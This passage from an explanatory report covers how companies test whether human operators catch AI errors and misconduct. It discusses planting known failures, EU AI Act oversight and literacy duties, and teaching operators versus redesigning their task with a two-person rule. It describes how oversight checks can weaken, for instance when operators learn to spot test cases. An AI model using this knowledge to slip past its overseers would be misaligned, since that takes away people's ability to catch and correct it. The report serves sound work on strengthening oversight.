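The practical solution is to plant cases. The company mixes known failures into ordinary work and records whether operators notice them. This makes a test feasible but distorts it in several ways.

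Operators may catch a larger share of misconduct in a test with many planted cases than in a normal week, because people who see failures more often may look harder for them. In visual searches such as luggage screening, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

Planted failures may also differ from real ones. If the company writes them, it will include only failures it has thought of, and they may be easier to spot than real ones. Past mistakes by the system are better material, but the company knows only about those that somebody caught. Once operators have spotted a few planted cases, they may also start looking for signs of a test instead of signs of misconduct.

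The company can partly correct for the frequency of planted cases by applying the acceptance rates from the test to the real mix of cases. If 4% of recommendations were wrong instead of 20%, the operators in the earlier example would have made 88% of decisions correctly before the course (0.96 × 90% + 0.04 × 40%) and 74% after it (0.96 × 75% + 0.04 × 55%). This assumes that they would accept the same share of wrong recommendations when these are rare, which may not hold because of the prevalence effect.

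Planting only a few cases at a time, over a long period, reduces the problem. If an operator reads 50 coverage answers a day and one of them is a planted mistake, the error rate rises only from 4% to about 6%, and after ten weeks the operator has seen 50 planted mistakes. This doesn't work for misconduct, where planting one session in 50 would make bad sessions about 20 times as common as they really are. The company should tell operators that it plants cases, but not which ones, and must make sure that nobody pays or refuses a real claim because of a planted case.

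### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act has required companies to address their staff's "AI literacy" since February 2025. Article 4 originally required the providers of AI systems and the companies using them (called deployers) to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy as far as they could. An amendment proposed in November 2025 would have replaced this duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The European Parliament wanted to keep a duty on companies and adopted its amendments by 569 votes to 45, as recorded in its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

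*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, requires providers and deployers to take steps to improve their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Commission had advised that even the older, stricter wording of Article 4 did not require companies to measure what their employees knew.

The duties for high-risk systems go further:

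- **Accuracy information.** The instructions for use must state the system's level of accuracy, the metrics used and any known circumstances that could affect it, according to the European Commission's *Article 13*. The information has to be comprehensible to deployers, but the article doesn't require providers to test whether it is.
- **Human oversight.** Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop it. This is a duty to make understanding possible, and a provider can fulfil it even if a particular overseer understands nothing.
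- **Competence.** Deployers must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. This comes closest to a requirement that overseers understand what they read, but the article sets no test and names no standard.

None of these articles requires proof of understanding. As of December 2026, the three articles on high-risk systems do not apply yet, because the July amendment postponed them to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt until their design changes significantly. The Act's list covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, so a system for water damage claims is probably not high-risk. Only Article 4 of the four would then apply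 to it.

In *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026) propose that companies go beyond the law and carry out documented competence assessments of everyone who oversees a high-risk system, at least once a year and whenever the system changes. They found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme achieves what Article 4 requires, and no validated way to measure whether it does. They therefore oppose certificates for now, because certificates could reward untested courses. A company that ran the trial described above would have better evidence of competence than an attendance list.

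### Teach people or change the task?

If a course fails, the company can improve it, or it can change what operators see and decide. The display could show the predictive value next to each flag. Software could send uncertain claims to a specialist and settle the rest, or an automatic check could replace most human approvals, as in Claude Code.

#### The case for teaching

In psychology, "boosting" means teaching people lasting skills that they can apply where they choose, rather than changing the situation so that they make better choices without learning anything. The one-hour medical lesson by Feufel and colleagues comes from this tradition. A skill can help in situations no designer foresaw, such as when a figure on the screen is outdated or a new monitor comes with two error rates and no explanation.

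Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, argue that people who don't understand how a system works have no sound basis for deciding when to rely on it, and would blindly accept or completely reject even a perfectly safe one. They want schools to make well-judged trust an explicit goal of lessons on machine learning, but they argue from theory and did not test such lessons.

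The best evidence that skills last comes from the trial of the double tree, but it measured only the first of the four outcomes, whether students could calculate a predictive value. There is much less evidence that courses improve decisions made with an AI system.

#### The case for redesign

Berger and colleagues think that people are bad at judging whether to trust an AI's advice, which they usually have to do because they see the advice before deciding. They propose that the operator and the AI judge each case separately. If the two agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. Nobody then has to judge the advice, and operators keep practising their own judgment.

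When the researchers applied this rule to their ten datasets, it produced more correct decisions than advice did in all ten, by 4.5 percentage points overall. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases. The rule also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all from a task in which people could hardly tell real hotel reviews from fake ones, so the second person did little better than chance.

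For the insurance company, suppose operators working alone are right on 70% of difficult claims and the AI on 80%, and that their mistakes are independent. Of 100 claims:

| First operator and AI | Claims | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 56 |
| Only the operator right | 14 | 9.8 (70% of 14) |
| Only the AI right | 24 | 16.8 (70% of 24) |
| Both wrong | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 82.6 |

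That is better than the 80 right decisions before the course and much better than the 71 after it, but 38 claims need a second operator. The gain also depends on the assumption of independence, and in the ten datasets people tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, the company would get about 80 right decisions and would pay for the extra work without any benefit.

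The two-person rule may be a poor choice for safety work, such as when an AI agent's wrong answer could expose thousands of customer records. The rule was more accurate overall than people with advice because the AI was usually right, but when the AI was wrong, the rule gave the right answer about 12 percentage points less often than they did. Berger and colleagues also calculated their results by combining decisions that people had already made, so the rule still needs a test in a working team.

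If a system settles ordinary claims automatically and sends an operator only the doubtful ones, the operator gets no practice on ordinary claims and may not notice when the system starts to fail on them. The law also limits redesign, because people must be able to override a high-risk system. In one case the law requires a redesign. Under Article 14, a deployer may generally act on a remote biometric identification only after at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

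#### Test both in one trial

A company can compare the course with a new display by randomly assigning its operators to get the course, the display, both, or neither. If the display alone does as well as both together, the course adds nothing to the decisions tested, and the company can save the time. It should then repeat the test with the display switched off or showing an outdated base rate, because a lasting skill should make a difference in those conditions.

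Some changes, such as correcting overconfident scores in the software, are worth making regardless of the trial's results. Teaching is harder to replace when the right response depends on information the software doesn't have, such as whether an agent has just gained access to customer records or how much harm a delay would do.
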